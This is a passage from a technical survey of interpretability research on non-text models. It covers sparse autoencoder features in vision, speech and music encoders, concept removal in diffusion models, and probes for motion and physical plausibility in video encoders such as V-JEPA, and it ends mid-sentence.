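If a dictionary changes between training runs, a researcher can claim less about its features. A "paw" feature that appears in only one of five runs may reflect one of many equally good ways to divide the activations. A researcher can check stability by matching each direction in one run to the closest direction in another and reporting the cosine similarities. Even a stable dictionary can be wrong, since two runs may repeat the same mistake.

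Good performance on a task does not replace this check. Dokme and Vishwanath trained one SAE normally and another whose output directions stayed random. Probes on the two sets of features classified actions with almost equal accuracy (19.7% and 19.6%), although the SAE with learned directions reconstructed the activations much better (R² of 0.910 against 0.578). Training SAEs on untrained networks provides a related control.

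### When features are not independent directions

An SAE represents an activation as a sum of a few directions, each at any strength. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a later study of DINOv2, Fel and colleagues argue that this description doesn't fit well. They propose that an activation is a sum of mixtures, such as one of animals, one of colours and one of textures. The shares within a mixture are at least zero and add up to 1, so a larger share for one animal, for example, leaves less for the others.

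Suppose the colour part of an activation is a mixture of brown, at (2, 0), and white, at (0, 2). An even mixture is at (1, 1), and every mixture lies on the line between brown and white, where the coordinates add up to 2. This affects SAEs in several ways.

An SAE limited to one feature for the mixed colour can learn a third direction, halfway between brown and white, and rebuild the colour exactly. This "light brown" feature would look like a separate concept, although the model only represents a position between brown and white. Another training run might put the extra feature closer to white, so this geometry could also explain part of the instability. SAE features tile the character count in language models in a similar way.

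Steering can also move an activation off the line, just as it can move one off a curve. Adding 3 × (1, 0) to the mixed colour gives (4, 1), which isn't a mixture of brown and white. The model never produces such an activation by itself, so we may learn little from its response about how it normally uses colour. A better edit moves the activation along the line, for example from (1, 1) to (2, 0), which adds brown and removes white.

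The proposal is still a hypothesis, and the "sand" example shows that some features can be changed fairly independently. The proposal matters most for properties that exclude one another or vary by degree, such as colour, pose and depth. For these, a researcher should look at groups of related features before treating each feature as a separate concept.

### Naming features without text

Researchers usually name a visual feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, with a heat map marking the active patches or a mask hiding the rest. Sharma looked at the 50 strongest patches for each feature together with the full photographs. One feature responded mainly to rear landing gear, but only on Boeing 737s, and sometimes to the area around the engine. Naming it "landing gear" would wrongly include other aircraft and leave out the engine area.

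Inspecting thousands of features by hand takes too long, so researchers often give a vision-language model the images that activate a feature most strongly and ask what they have in common. The model may describe the most noticeable object instead of the feature. For example, if many of the images show birds on branches, it may describe a feature for branches as "bird perched on a branch".

Ferrando and colleagues gave the vision-language model a plain white image instead of example images, added the feature's direction to the activations at every position in the image encoder, and asked the model what the image showed. For the branch feature, the answer was a "dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries". They also tried steering the feature while giving the model the top images.

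To test a feature's description, the researchers had an image generator draw pictures from it and paired these with random photographs. The table shows the fraction of pairs in which the feature responded more strongly to the generated picture, where chance is 0.5.

| Source of the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top images with masks | 0.723 | 0.768 |
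| Top images with heat maps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Steering and masks | 0.788 | 0.823 |
| Steering and heat maps | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone is the least accurate method on this test, but adding it improves both kinds of example-based description and reduces confusion between objects and backgrounds. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 features on which steering and top images disagreed most about location. With heat maps, the descriptions from top images named an animal instead of a background for over 40% of these features. With masks, the share was 6–8%, so hiding the rest of the picture prevents much of this confusion.

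Descriptions from steering also became more accurate as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters. Random directions produced much worse descriptions, so the descriptions depend on the feature. However, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) points out that the method needs a language model whose representations align with the image encoder's. An encoder such as DINOv2 would first need a connector. A feature that is hard to put into words would still get a fluent description.

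Ferrando and colleagues took the best description of each feature from all methods and kept it only if it passed minimum scores for location and for the response to generated pictures. About 5,000 of the 7,690 live features in Gemma 3's encoder had a description that passed, which leaves roughly a third without a reliable name.

### Features that flicker in video

An SAE processes each patch separately, so it treats two successive frames of a video as unrelated. Suppose it keeps only the k strongest features in each patch, and feature A is the weakest one kept, with a strength of 1.01, while feature B is dropped at 1.00. If the two strengths swap in the next frame, A disappears and B appears, although the scene has hardly changed.

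Dokme and Vishwanath measured this flicker on short clips of hands moving objects. They correlated each feature's strength in one frame with its strength in the next. The average correlation was 0.435 for DINOv2's own activations but 0.277 for the features of a standard SAE with k = 64. A feature for a hand might therefore be active in frame 3, inactive in frame 4 and active again in frame 6.

Their spatio-temporal SAE adds terms to the loss:

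L = L_base + λₜL_time + λₛL_space

L_base is the usual reconstruction loss, with a small addition to prevent dead features. L_time compares the features at one patch with those at the same patch in the next frame:

L_time = −log [exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)]

Here s₊ is the cosine similarity between the features of the two matching patches. The sum covers this pair and the pairs formed with other patches, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is low when the matching pair is much more similar than the other pairs. Including the other pairs prevents the SAE from giving all patches the same features. L_space does the same for horizontal neighbours within a frame.

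With τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.8 for the matching patch and 0.6 for a single alternative give a fraction of e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶) = 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. If flicker reduces the matching patch's similarity to 0.5, the fraction falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31.

Some versions also use a nested dictionary, called a Matryoshka SAE, in which the first 1,228 of 6,144 features have to give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves. This encourages those features to represent the broad content of the scene. The table shows results for DINOv2, including how accurately a linear probe identifies the action from 174 possibilities.

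| Features | R² | Correlation between frames | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Standard SAE, smoothed afterwards | – | 0.280 | 7.1% |
| With L_time | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| With L_time, nested | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| With L_time, nested, tuned for stability | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

L_time by itself reduces the flicker only slightly and lowers the explained variance by almost a third. The nested version is more stable, and with different settings its features vary less between frames than the original activations do. This may not be an improvement, because an SAE should describe the model's state, including real changes from one frame to the next.

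L_time also compares patches by position, so it doesn't follow moving objects. When a ball rolls from one patch to another, the loss still encourages the first patch to keep its features. This may explain the weaker results on Kinetics-400, whose clips have more camera movement. Accuracy there was 33.3% with the original activations, 28.3% with a standard SAE and 30.5% with L_time. At DINOv2's layer 7, on the first set of clips, L_time reduced accuracy from 11.3% to 2.4%.

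The largest reported gain is in retrieving clips that match a short description of an action. With DINOv2, the first result was correct 4.6% of the time using the original activations, 13.0% using the standard SAE and 13.1% using the temporal SAE, so L_time contributed almost nothing. With VideoMAE, the standard SAE improved the figure from 13.4% to 25.6%, and the best version with an added loss term was slightly worse, at 25.1%.

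Much of this gain may come from giving the retrieval system 6,144 numbers per clip, compared with 768 for the original activations. When Dokme and Vishwanath instead used the SAE's 768-number reconstruction of DINOv2's activations, most of the gain disappeared, and retrieval reached only 5.4%, compared with 4.6% for the original activations. They take this small improvement as evidence that the sparse features themselves help.

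L_time seems to concentrate information about actions in fewer features. Setting the ten features with the largest probe weights to zero reduced accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random features made almost no difference. With a standard SAE, removing the top ten lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. These tests show which features the probe uses, but DINOv2 itself may not use them in the same way.

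### Removing concepts from diffusion models

A diffusion model produces pictures, so a researcher can directly see the effect of changing a feature. Cywiński and Deja's 2025 method, *SAeUron*, changes features to stop a text-to-image model from drawing a chosen concept. They trained one SAE on activations from many denoising steps and looked for features that were much more active for the unwanted concept than for others. They then suppressed these features during generation, without changing the model's weights. They could remove several concepts at once with the same SAE.

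This makes the intervention easy to inspect, because the researcher can look at what each suppressed feature responds to. It also makes the intervention easy to undo, because anyone with the model's weights can run the model without the SAE. The method therefore suits a company that controls access to its model better than one that publishes the weights.

Steering generated images doesn't require an especially sparse SAE. Joseph and colleagues found 122,631 active features per CLS token in an SAE for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator. Others had already steered generated images with this SAE. That is too many features for a person to read through, but a person can still change one feature and look at the resulting image.

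The denoising step affects what a feature can represent. Early on, a feature for fur may reflect little more than a prediction that an animal will appear. Its typical strength may also change as the picture becomes clearer, so a single threshold for counting it as active could miss it early on or count it too often later. The noised photographs used to train a probe for each noise level can also be used to set a threshold for each step.

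The timing of an edit matters too. In the last steps, suppressing a feature for an object's position will probably come too late to change the layout, while suppressing one for surface texture may still have an effect. Editing at every step avoids having to choose when to edit, but it inserts the SAE's reconstruction error each time. Over 50 steps, these errors can change parts of the picture unrelated to the concept, unless the researcher adds the error back at each step, as Stevens and colleagues do for a single pass.

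## Finding and naming features in sound

Sounds add together, whereas an object in a photograph hides whatever is behind it. A 20-millisecond slice of a phone call may contain part of a vowel, the speaker's pitch, accent and annoyance, and the noise of a passing bus, and an audio model has to fit all of this into one vector. These properties also affect one another's meaning. Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *AR&D* that "I'm fine" can mean that someone is well or, in an angry voice, that they are not.

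Judging features by ear is slow. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, calculated the listening time for one SAE with 65,536 features. If only 1% of the features are active, playing ten 10-second clips for each active feature takes about 18 hours, not counting time to think. Playing only the slice on which a feature is strongest doesn't help, because 20 milliseconds is too short to recognise. A longer excerpt is recognisable but may contain other sounds unrelated to the feature.

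### How speech encoders represent sound

Whisper first converts a recording into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. Its encoder turns the grid into vectors, and its decoder uses them to write a transcript. OpenAI trained both parts together on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech.

HuBERT, an encoder from Meta, takes the raw waveform and has no decoder. It is trained to predict labels for hidden parts of a recording. Each label is the number of a group of similar sounds, and each round of training uses labels from the previous round's model, so HuBERT needs no transcripts. Like Whisper's encoder, it produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio, which makes the two fairly easy to compare.

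### Making Whisper's features audible

*Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (EllenaR, 2023) was probably the first attempt to listen to Whisper's features. EllenaR ran 10,000 two-second clips through the smallest version of the model, which has four encoder layers, then found the clips on which each neuron was most active and amplified the sound around the peak. Of the first 50 neurons in the third layer's MLP, 40 received a label, usually a speech sound such as "m", "ch" or "th". SAE features from the residual stream also often matched phonemes, the basic speech sounds of a language. EllenaR found nothing recognisable in the first two layers, perhaps because they respond to patterns of frequency.

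The clips that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead a listener, because a label based on them describes only the upper part of the neuron's activation range. Two neurons seemed to respond to a single phoneme until EllenaR played clips that activated them less and heard other sounds. Konstantine Sadov later also reported both recognisable neurons and mixed meanings in this model.

EllenaR also replaced the encoder's vectors for the first second of a clip with vectors from silent padding. The first two words disappeared from the transcript and the rest stayed the same. Replacing half a second in the middle removed the words spoken there. Information about a word thus seems to stay near the time it is spoken, although these are single demonstrations on one clip.

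### Sparse autoencoders on every layer

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on all 12 encoder layers of HuBERT-base and Whisper-small. Each SAE had 6,144 features, eight times the width of the activations, and was trained on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. The limit of 50 active features per vector was an average over each batch, so busy moments could use more features than quiet ones.

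To test stability, the researchers trained SAEs on HuBERT from two random starting points and compared when their features were active. Two features matched if they were both active on more than half of the frames where either was active. For example, if each is active on 100 frames and they share 70, the overlap is 70/130, or 54%, so they match. The table shows the share of features that had a match.

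| HuBERT layer | Speech | Sound events | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 55% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% | 37% |

The main result, that over half of the features are stable, holds for speech in layers 10 and 12 but not in the earlier layers in the table. The study doesn't report this test for Whisper. The figures for sound events and music may be lower partly because some features are rarely active on those recordings. At most 3% of features matched between HuBERT and Whisper, so a labelled dictionary for one model is of little use for the other.

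Some single features corresponded to whispering, laughter, sighs or sneezing, and two in HuBERT's layer 11 marked the beginning and end of speech. The researchers found no reliable single feature for breathing or animal sounds. They also labelled features with phonemes and counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature had the right label. Accuracy was 92% for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT, but this test is lenient because each frame has about 50 active features, which give it many chances to include the right phoneme.

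### How many features carry a vowel

Aparin and colleagues tested how widely the model spreads a concept, using recordings of five people pronouncing letters. They ranked the SAE features by how well they distinguished the letter "A" from other vowels, removed them in that order, and retrained a classifier after each removal. The classifier could hardly recognise "A" once 1,152 features (19%) were gone, but it recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% were gone.

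This gap shows that the features separate the vowels to some extent, but also that over a thousand features carry some information about a single vowel. When the researchers started with no features and added the best ones, they needed only one or two to recognise a vowel. A feature can therefore detect a concept well even if the model also stores that concept elsewhere. The researchers had to delete about 2,000 features to remove a speaker's accent, so an engineer who deleted a few "accent" features to protect privacy would leave most of the information about the accent in place.

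The number of features that must be removed to erase a vowel depends on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, removing only 160 to 400 features (roughly 3–6%) was enough. Aparin and colleagues trust the higher figure from the classifier without a penalty more, because the penalty can hide information that is still present. But they concede that the classifier without a penalty is unstable, since it has more features than training recordings.

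Even the lower figure exceeds the few tens of features that they cite for removing a concept from a text model. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) provides separate evidence that audio processing is more distributed than text processing. When the researchers kept only a small share of an audio language model's components, such as 10%, the model generally retained less of its performance on audio than on text.

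### Steering Whisper away from invented speech

Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences for recordings that contain only noise. Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these cases from SAE features and selected the 100 features with the largest weights. They then changed each feature's strength in the direction that made a false detection less likely:

h′ = D(f(h) + αs)

Here f(h) gives the feature strengths for an activation h, D rebuilds an activation from them, and α sets the strength of the change. The value of s is +1 or −1 for the selected features and 0 for the rest. As a baseline, they steered with the difference between the average activations for recordings with and without false detections.

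| Test | No steering | Difference of averages | SAE, α = 1 | SAE, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detections, Musan (noise) | 33% | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| False detections, FSD50K (sound events) | 26% | 15% | 9% | 1% |
| False detections, WHAM | 51% | 32% | 14% | 3% |
| Word errors on real speech | 5.1% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 98.4% |

At α = 1, false detections fell by about 70% on average, and transcription became only slightly worse. At α = 3, false detections almost disappeared, but Whisper also lost almost all of its ability to transcribe speech. A test that used only noise recordings would have missed this loss and made α = 3 look like the better setting.

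Some of the improvement comes from inserting the SAE rather than from steering. On WHAM, inserting it without changing any features lowered false detections from 51% to 36%. The measure is also indirect, because it counts how often Whisper estimates the probability of no speech at below 0.5, not how many invented sentences remain in the transcripts.

### The comparison with EEG

Aparin and colleagues also compared the features with EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They used data from 19 people who each listened to 15 minutes of audiobooks, and tested 1,000 frequently active features from each model against one electrode. After correcting for the number of tests, about 1% of Whisper's features and 1.5% of HuBERT's correlated significantly with the EEG signal, at delays of up to half a second. Many of these features responded to particular vowels.

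According to the abstract, this suggests that the features align with human neural processing, which seems too strong a claim for 10 to 15 features in each thousand. Vowels are among the louder parts of speech, and EEG signals follow changes in loudness. Comparing the features with loudness alone would show whether they explain anything more about the brain's response.

### Naming features with captions

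Captioning models can save researchers much of the listening, but they miss fine detail. Aparin and colleagues joined the moments of audio when a feature was active, captioned the result, and had a language model summarise the captions. The resulting labels identified features for ringing alarms, birdsong and guitars, but the label for a feature that responded to the syllable "ba" was "a man is speaking". The captioning model had learned mostly from music and everyday sounds, so it lacked the vocabulary for speech sounds.

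AR&D, the method of Faisal and colleagues, selects the clips more carefully. They trained SAEs on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, and scored each clip for each feature by

r = μ × c

where μ is the feature's average strength over the clip and c is the fraction of the clip's tokens on which it is active. Suppose a clip has ten tokens. A feature with a strength of 10 on one token and 0 on the rest has μ = 1 and c = 0.1, so r = 0.1. In a second clip, the feature has a strength of 1 on eight tokens, which gives μ = 0.8, c = 0.8 and r = 0.64. The average alone would favour the first clip, but the second gives the captioning model a longer example of the sound.

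To find features with a clear meaning, the researchers used CLAP, which matches sounds to captions as CLIP does for images. They kept the 5,000 features whose top four clips were most similar to one another, compared with the four lowest-scoring clips. An audio language model captioned the top clips, and Llama 3 summarised what the captions had in common.

The names had an F1 score of 0.60 when compared with the labels in FSD50K. F1 combines the share of names that are right with the share of labels they cover, and a perfect score is 1. Choosing clips by average strength alone gave 0.42, and using the model's original neurons gave 0.08. Experts listened to the top clips for 50 randomly selected concepts and rated the names 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for names based on neurons.

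These ratings cover only features that had passed the filter, so they overestimate how well the method names a typical feature. The experts also heard the same clips that were used to name the features. A feature called "dog barking" could get the top rating because dogs bark in its four top clips, even if it doesn't respond to most other barking. Playing new recordings of barking to the model would test this.

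Steering provides some evidence that the names are useful. Raising features for happiness changed the model's answer from "neutral" to "happy" in 75% of samples, and steering from "happy" to "angry" worked in 47%. Steering neurons instead of features produced the intended change in at most 13%. Faisal and colleagues didn't report whether the model still recognised the same words, so we can't tell whether a feature separates the tone of "I'm fine" from its content.

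### Features in a music generator

Music raises a different problem, because listeners can recognise patterns they have no word for. Singh and colleagues trained SAEs on five layers of MusicGen, a transformer that generates music as a sequence of sound codes. They discarded features active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of tracks. With some settings, thousands of features remained for the large version of MusicGen, while the small version rarely had more than 100. The upper limit removes features too general to name, but it could also remove a feature for something as common as a steady beat.

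Gemini, a multimodal model, proposed a name for each feature based on its ten top clips. Audio classifiers generated other names, CLAP scored how well each name fitted the clips, and human listeners chose between names in a separate study. Many features matched familiar genres, instruments or kinds of sound. Others grouped clips that clearly sounded alike but had no established name in music theory. The clips describe these features better than a forced name, which would hide what is new about them.

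Singh and colleagues also steered the model by adding a feature's direction while it generated music from the prompt "Simple melody". They used CLAP to check whether this moved the music closer to the feature's top clips. They call this a proof of concept. Because they looked for the features that steered best, the experiment doesn't show how often steering works.

Some properties of sound can be measured instead of described in words. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps from SAE features to pitch, loudness and timbre (the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin). These maps let them track the three properties as a text-to-music model generated a piece.

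The best place to read or edit a music model also differs from the best place in a text model. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) found that probes on MusicGen worked better on activations averaged over time than on those of the last token, the usual choice in similar work on text. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) reports that several music diffusion models have individual layers that take in the text prompt and control properties such as tempo, mood or vocals. Steering one of these layers should therefore disturb the rest of the music less than steering every layer.

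### Tracing errors in speech recognition

The same information about speakers and noise is available in transcription models without an SAE. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on time-averaged vectors from the encoder of Whisper-large-v3. At the best layers, the probes identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy and distinguished four accents with 97.0% accuracy. When asked for the speaker's gender, Qwen2-Audio, which uses the same encoder, was right only 87.8% of the time.

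The researchers then looked for signs of hallucination in the decoder. They collected noise recordings that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words and trained a probe to separate them from real speech. The probe made no mistakes in layers 10 to 28. Whisper's internal state therefore contained the information that there was no speech, even though the model wrote a transcript.

Another probe used the decoder's state at the end of a transcript to predict whether the transcript was perfect or among the worst. It reached 93.4% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and 88.1% on a more varied collection. For Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 70.2% and 83.6%. Glazer and colleagues describe this as predicting hallucinations, but a high error rate can also come from ordinary mishearing. The test left out transcripts with only a few errors, which would be harder to classify and are probably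 more common in practice.

They also studied repetition, where Whisper writes the same words over and over. On 102 recordings prone to this, they replaced activations in the decoder with ones from a clean recording. Replacing the output of cross-attention, through which the decoder reads the encoder's vectors, stopped the repetition in 76% of cases at layer 23 and in another 13% at layer 18. Replacing the activations of just one head in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1%. Replacing those of self-attention or the MLPs had no measurable effect.

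The fault therefore seems to lie in how the decoder reads the sound. Glazer and colleagues suggest that engineers could adjust these components without harming ordinary transcription, but the experiment covered only recordings that cause repetition. The steering results at α = 3 show why ordinary speech needs testing too.

Their third case concerns words that fit the context but not the sound, such as "white rice" when the speaker said "white lice". Whisper made this kind of error on 153 of 700 synthetic sentences. Patching activations from white noise into parts of the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153, which suggests that the encoder contributes expectations about meaning. This evidence is weaker than the count implies, because the researchers tried many components and apparently counted a sentence as restored if any one of them worked. They also don't report how often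 the same patches introduced errors into sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly. White noise may also push the model into unfamiliar states, as random noise probably does in text models.

Whisper's encoder has no vocabulary, so Glazer and colleagues built an "encoder lens" that skips the remaining layers and passes an intermediate state straight to the decoder. Up to about layer 22 of 32, the decoder mostly produced nothing or punctuation. Around layer 26, one sentence that began "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". From layer 27, many transcripts became repetitive, and only the last two layers gave normal text.

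With Qwen2-Audio, the lens instead returned "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever the language. Since both models use the same encoder, the difference must come largely from their decoders. The lens shows what a decoder outputs when it receives an unfamiliar state, and this output may reflect little of what the encoder represented at that layer.

### Good predictions from unreadable features

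Many of these studies treat accurate reconstruction as a sign that an SAE has captured the model's state. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accuracy and readability go together in seven audio encoders. Besides SAEs, the researchers trained transcoders, sparse networks that here predict the next layer's activations from the current layer's. A readable path through the layers would connect features that each respond to one labelled class of sound, so a person could follow "laughter" from one layer to the next.

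The best transcoders explained 99.8% of the variance in the next layer, but in the small version of Whisper they contained no readable routes. Across the layers and models tested, the correlation between explained variance and how often features had a single meaning was only 0.123, so each accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other.

Part of the reason may be that each layer only adds to the residual stream. If a layer's contribution makes up 1% of the next activation's variance, a transcoder that copies its input can explain about 99% of that variance, even if its features have nothing to do with what the layer does. The absence of readable routes also depends on the labels, because a clear feature for the vowel "a" would look mixed if the labels named emotions or sound events. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem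 by using artificial data with known features. Its SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

The encoders in the audit also differed in how widely they spread information across features. In CLAP-HTSAT, a version of CLAP, about eight SAE features on average held most of the evidence for a label. Speech encoders used larger sets of features with more mixed meanings, which agrees with the vowel experiment. Deleting eight features is therefore a realistic way to remove a concept from CLAP-HTSAT, but would probably leave the concept recognisable in a speech encoder.

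Batra and colleagues then degraded the recordings, for example to imitate poor acoustic conditions. The small Whisper model's overall vectors kept nearly the same direction, but the features that a classifier relied on stopped being active, and the classifier's score fell more than it did with any other encoder. Aparin and colleagues tested a different kind of stability, whether features reappear when training starts again. A monitor that uses a "laughter" feature would also need testing on noisy recordings, because the feature may stop being active while the model's overall state looks unchanged.

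## Measuring motion and physics inside video encoders

A moving ball's speed and direction are continuous quantities, unlike the presence or absence of laughter in a clip. Researchers can generate clips of moving balls in a simulator, where they know both values, and measure how closely a probe recovers them from a video encoder's activations. Most of this work studies the V-JEPA family of encoders, which learn by predicting their own representations of the hidden parts of a clip, and the VideoMAE family, which learn by filling in the hidden pixels.

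### Probing for speed and direction

For a continuous quantity such as speed, the probe predicts the number directly, without the σ that turns a score into a probability:

ŷ = w·h + b

Training minimises the squared error (ŷ − y)², and R² on new clips measures how well the probe predicts speed. A probe that always predicts the average speed scores about 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Direction needs a different target because angles wrap around. Headings of 350° and 10° are only 20° apart, but their plain average is 180°, which points the opposite way. Training on degrees would also penalise a probe heavily for answering 10° when the truth is 350°. The solution is to predict two numbers that change smoothly all the way round the circle:

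(cos θ, sin θ) ≈ Wh + b

The researcher then converts the pair back into an angle. For 350° the pair is (0.985, −0.174), and for 10° it is (0.985, 0.174). Their average, (0.985, 0), correctly points to 0°. Errors should also be measured the shorter way around the circle, so that they never exceed 180° and random guessing gives an average error of 90°.

The result also depends on whether h is the average activation over the whole clip, as in a pooled probe, or the activation at a single position, as in a patch-level probe. Suppose a ball rolls from left to right. A patch on the left may record that the ball was there early, and a patch on the right that it was there late. A pooled probe can combine this information to recover the direction, even at a layer where no single patch represents it.

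### Position as a shortcut

If balls that roll right usually start on the left, a probe can read the direction from the first frame without any information about motion. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) found this problem in its own test clips. SigLIP, which encodes each frame as a separate image, did almost as well on direction as V-JEPA. The table shows the probes' scores.

| Encoder | Direction of motion | Speed | Forward or reversed clip |
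|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (images) | 97.4 | 73.5 | 65.3 |
| VideoMAE | 95.7 | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| V-JEPA | 98.8 | 81.2 | 80.8 |

The last column separates the encoders better, because a reversed clip contains the same frames as the original. A harder three-way test, apparently of how much a clip had been sped up or slowed down, separated them further. SigLIP scored 36.4, close to the 33.3 expected by chance, and V-JEPA scored 86.7.

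Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, also reversed clips, this time of people handling objects. A classifier using V-JEPA's features was more likely to switch to the opposite action, for example from pushing to pulling, than one using VideoMAEv2's. V-JEPA scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 on a measure of these switches.

*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) describes two tests that control for position more strictly. The first fits velocity probes to the vector from a single frame, then to those from two successive frames, then to those from a longer window. A probe that needs two frames may be subtracting one position from the other, so its success shows that the encoder stores positions but not whether it computes velocity. The second test renders two scenes with the ball in the same place but moving in opposite directions, so the ball's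 position carries no information about its direction.

### The Physics Emergence Zone

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of motion in these encoders. It compares several sizes of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. For motion, the researchers used 392 simulated clips of a single ball on a frictionless floor, filmed from above for two thirds of a second. The clips covered eight directions and seven speeds, with seven random starting positions for each combination, which makes the first-frame shortcut much less useful.

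To test physics more broadly, they used IntPhys, a benchmark of simulated scenes. Half of its labelled scenes are possible, and in the others an object vanishes behind a screen, changes shape or jumps from one place to another. A linear probe classified each scene as possible or impossible. Its accuracy was near chance in the early layers, rose sharply to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network, and declined towards the output. The pattern was the same for all three kinds of violation.

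Joseph and colleagues call this transition the Physics Emergence Zone, but it may reflect a more general sensitivity to whether a clip is coherent over time. Detecting shuffled frames also became possible at a similar depth, whereas counting objects, classifying images and recognising everyday actions showed no such jump.

Probes could read speed and acceleration from the first layers onwards, but could read direction well only from the zone. This may be because a fast ball crosses more patches than a slow one, so the set of patches it crosses is enough to estimate its speed. Reversing the clip leaves that set unchanged, so estimating direction also requires the order in which the ball crossed them.

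In V-JEPA 2-L, which has 24 layers, pooled probes recovered direction moderately well in early layers, but patch-level probes became reliable only between layers 7 and 8. At about the same depth, a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half. Before the zone, then, the model has scattered, partial, location-specific information about direction, whereas after it many individual patches encode the direction itself, in a form that doesn't depend on where the ball is.

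Probes were less accurate on scenes with several objects. On CLEVRER, a set of simulated clips of colliding blocks and balls, the researchers trained a separate probe for each object, and R² rose at a similar depth. Judging by their plots, however, it stayed below about 0.4, compared with the 0.97 they report for a single ball.

The February preprint described physical variables as becoming "accessible" in the zone. The abstract of the version published in July 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, changes this to "linearly accessible", a narrower claim because a more powerful probe might find the variables earlier. The new abstract also calls the representations "brain-like" and compares the order in which speed and direction appear to the primate visual system, where area V1 detects local motion and area MT combines it over larger regions. The preprint made this comparison only in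 its discussion and appendix. The comparison rests on a resemblance between published descriptions, and the preprint reports no brain recordings. The detailed figures on subspaces, attention and steering are in the preprint.

### Angles between motion and plausibility

Direction and physical plausibility both become readable in the zone, so the model might use one to work out the other. Joseph and colleagues tested this by taking the subspace spanned by the weight vectors of many probes for each quantity and measuring the angles between the subspaces. An average angle of 90° would mean that two subspaces are orthogonal. In the middle layers, the average angle with the plausibility subspace was about 69° to 75° for direction and 80° to 83° for speed.

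The difference between direction and speed has a simple explanation. In a space of d dimensions, a random vector makes an angle of about

arccos √(k/d)

with a subspace of k dimensions. V-JEPA 2-L has d = 1,024. The subspace for direction had up to 136 dimensions in these layers, and k = 128 gives 69°. For speed k was around 25, which gives 81°. The measured angles are therefore what unrelated subspaces of these sizes would produce, and direction appears closer to plausibility only because its subspace is larger. Joseph and colleagues make a similar comparison and find that the overlaps match chance.

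They conclude that this rules out any reuse of direction in judging plausibility, but the angles rule out only the simplest form of reuse, where both probes pick up the same stored signal. A transformer layer can read direction from one subspace and write a plausibility signal to another. For example, a ball that abruptly changes course is implausible because of how its direction changes over time. A model could compute this from direction and still store the result at right angles to the direction signal.

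### Blocking attention to nearby patches

Joseph and colleagues also looked for attention heads that might compare a ball's position from one moment to the next. In the zone, some heads began to attend mainly to positions nearby in space and time, while others kept attending over long distances.

To test whether this local attention matters, they set attention weights to zero for all positions within a chosen distance, only in the zone, and rescaled the remaining weights. They then trained probes on the result. V-JEPA 2 divides a 16-frame clip into eight time steps of 196 patches each, so they could set separate distance limits for space (in patches) and time (in steps).

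| Attention blocked within | Direction, R² | Possible or impossible | ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| 13 patches and 6 time steps | below 0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

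Blocking three patches or one time step hardly affects direction, but blocking both almost erases it. The model can apparently work out direction from either nearby patches or nearby moments, so testing the two limits only separately would have suggested that local attention doesn't matter. Blocking both barely changes ImageNet accuracy, so the damage is specific to motion, at least at this setting. With the widest limits everything fails, so we can learn little about motion from that result.

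The table only partly supports Joseph and colleagues' interpretation that one mechanism underlies both direction and plausibility. With three time steps blocked, plausibility is at chance while direction is still easy to read. With both narrow limits, direction is nearly gone while plausibility stays at 61.7%. The two seem to depend on overlapping but different sets of connections. The experiment removes only nearby connections, so blocking a similar amount of distant attention would be a useful further control.

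### A ring of neurons and dozens of directions

Many individual neurons in the zone respond to direction in a regular way. Joseph and colleagues described each neuron's activation by

y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

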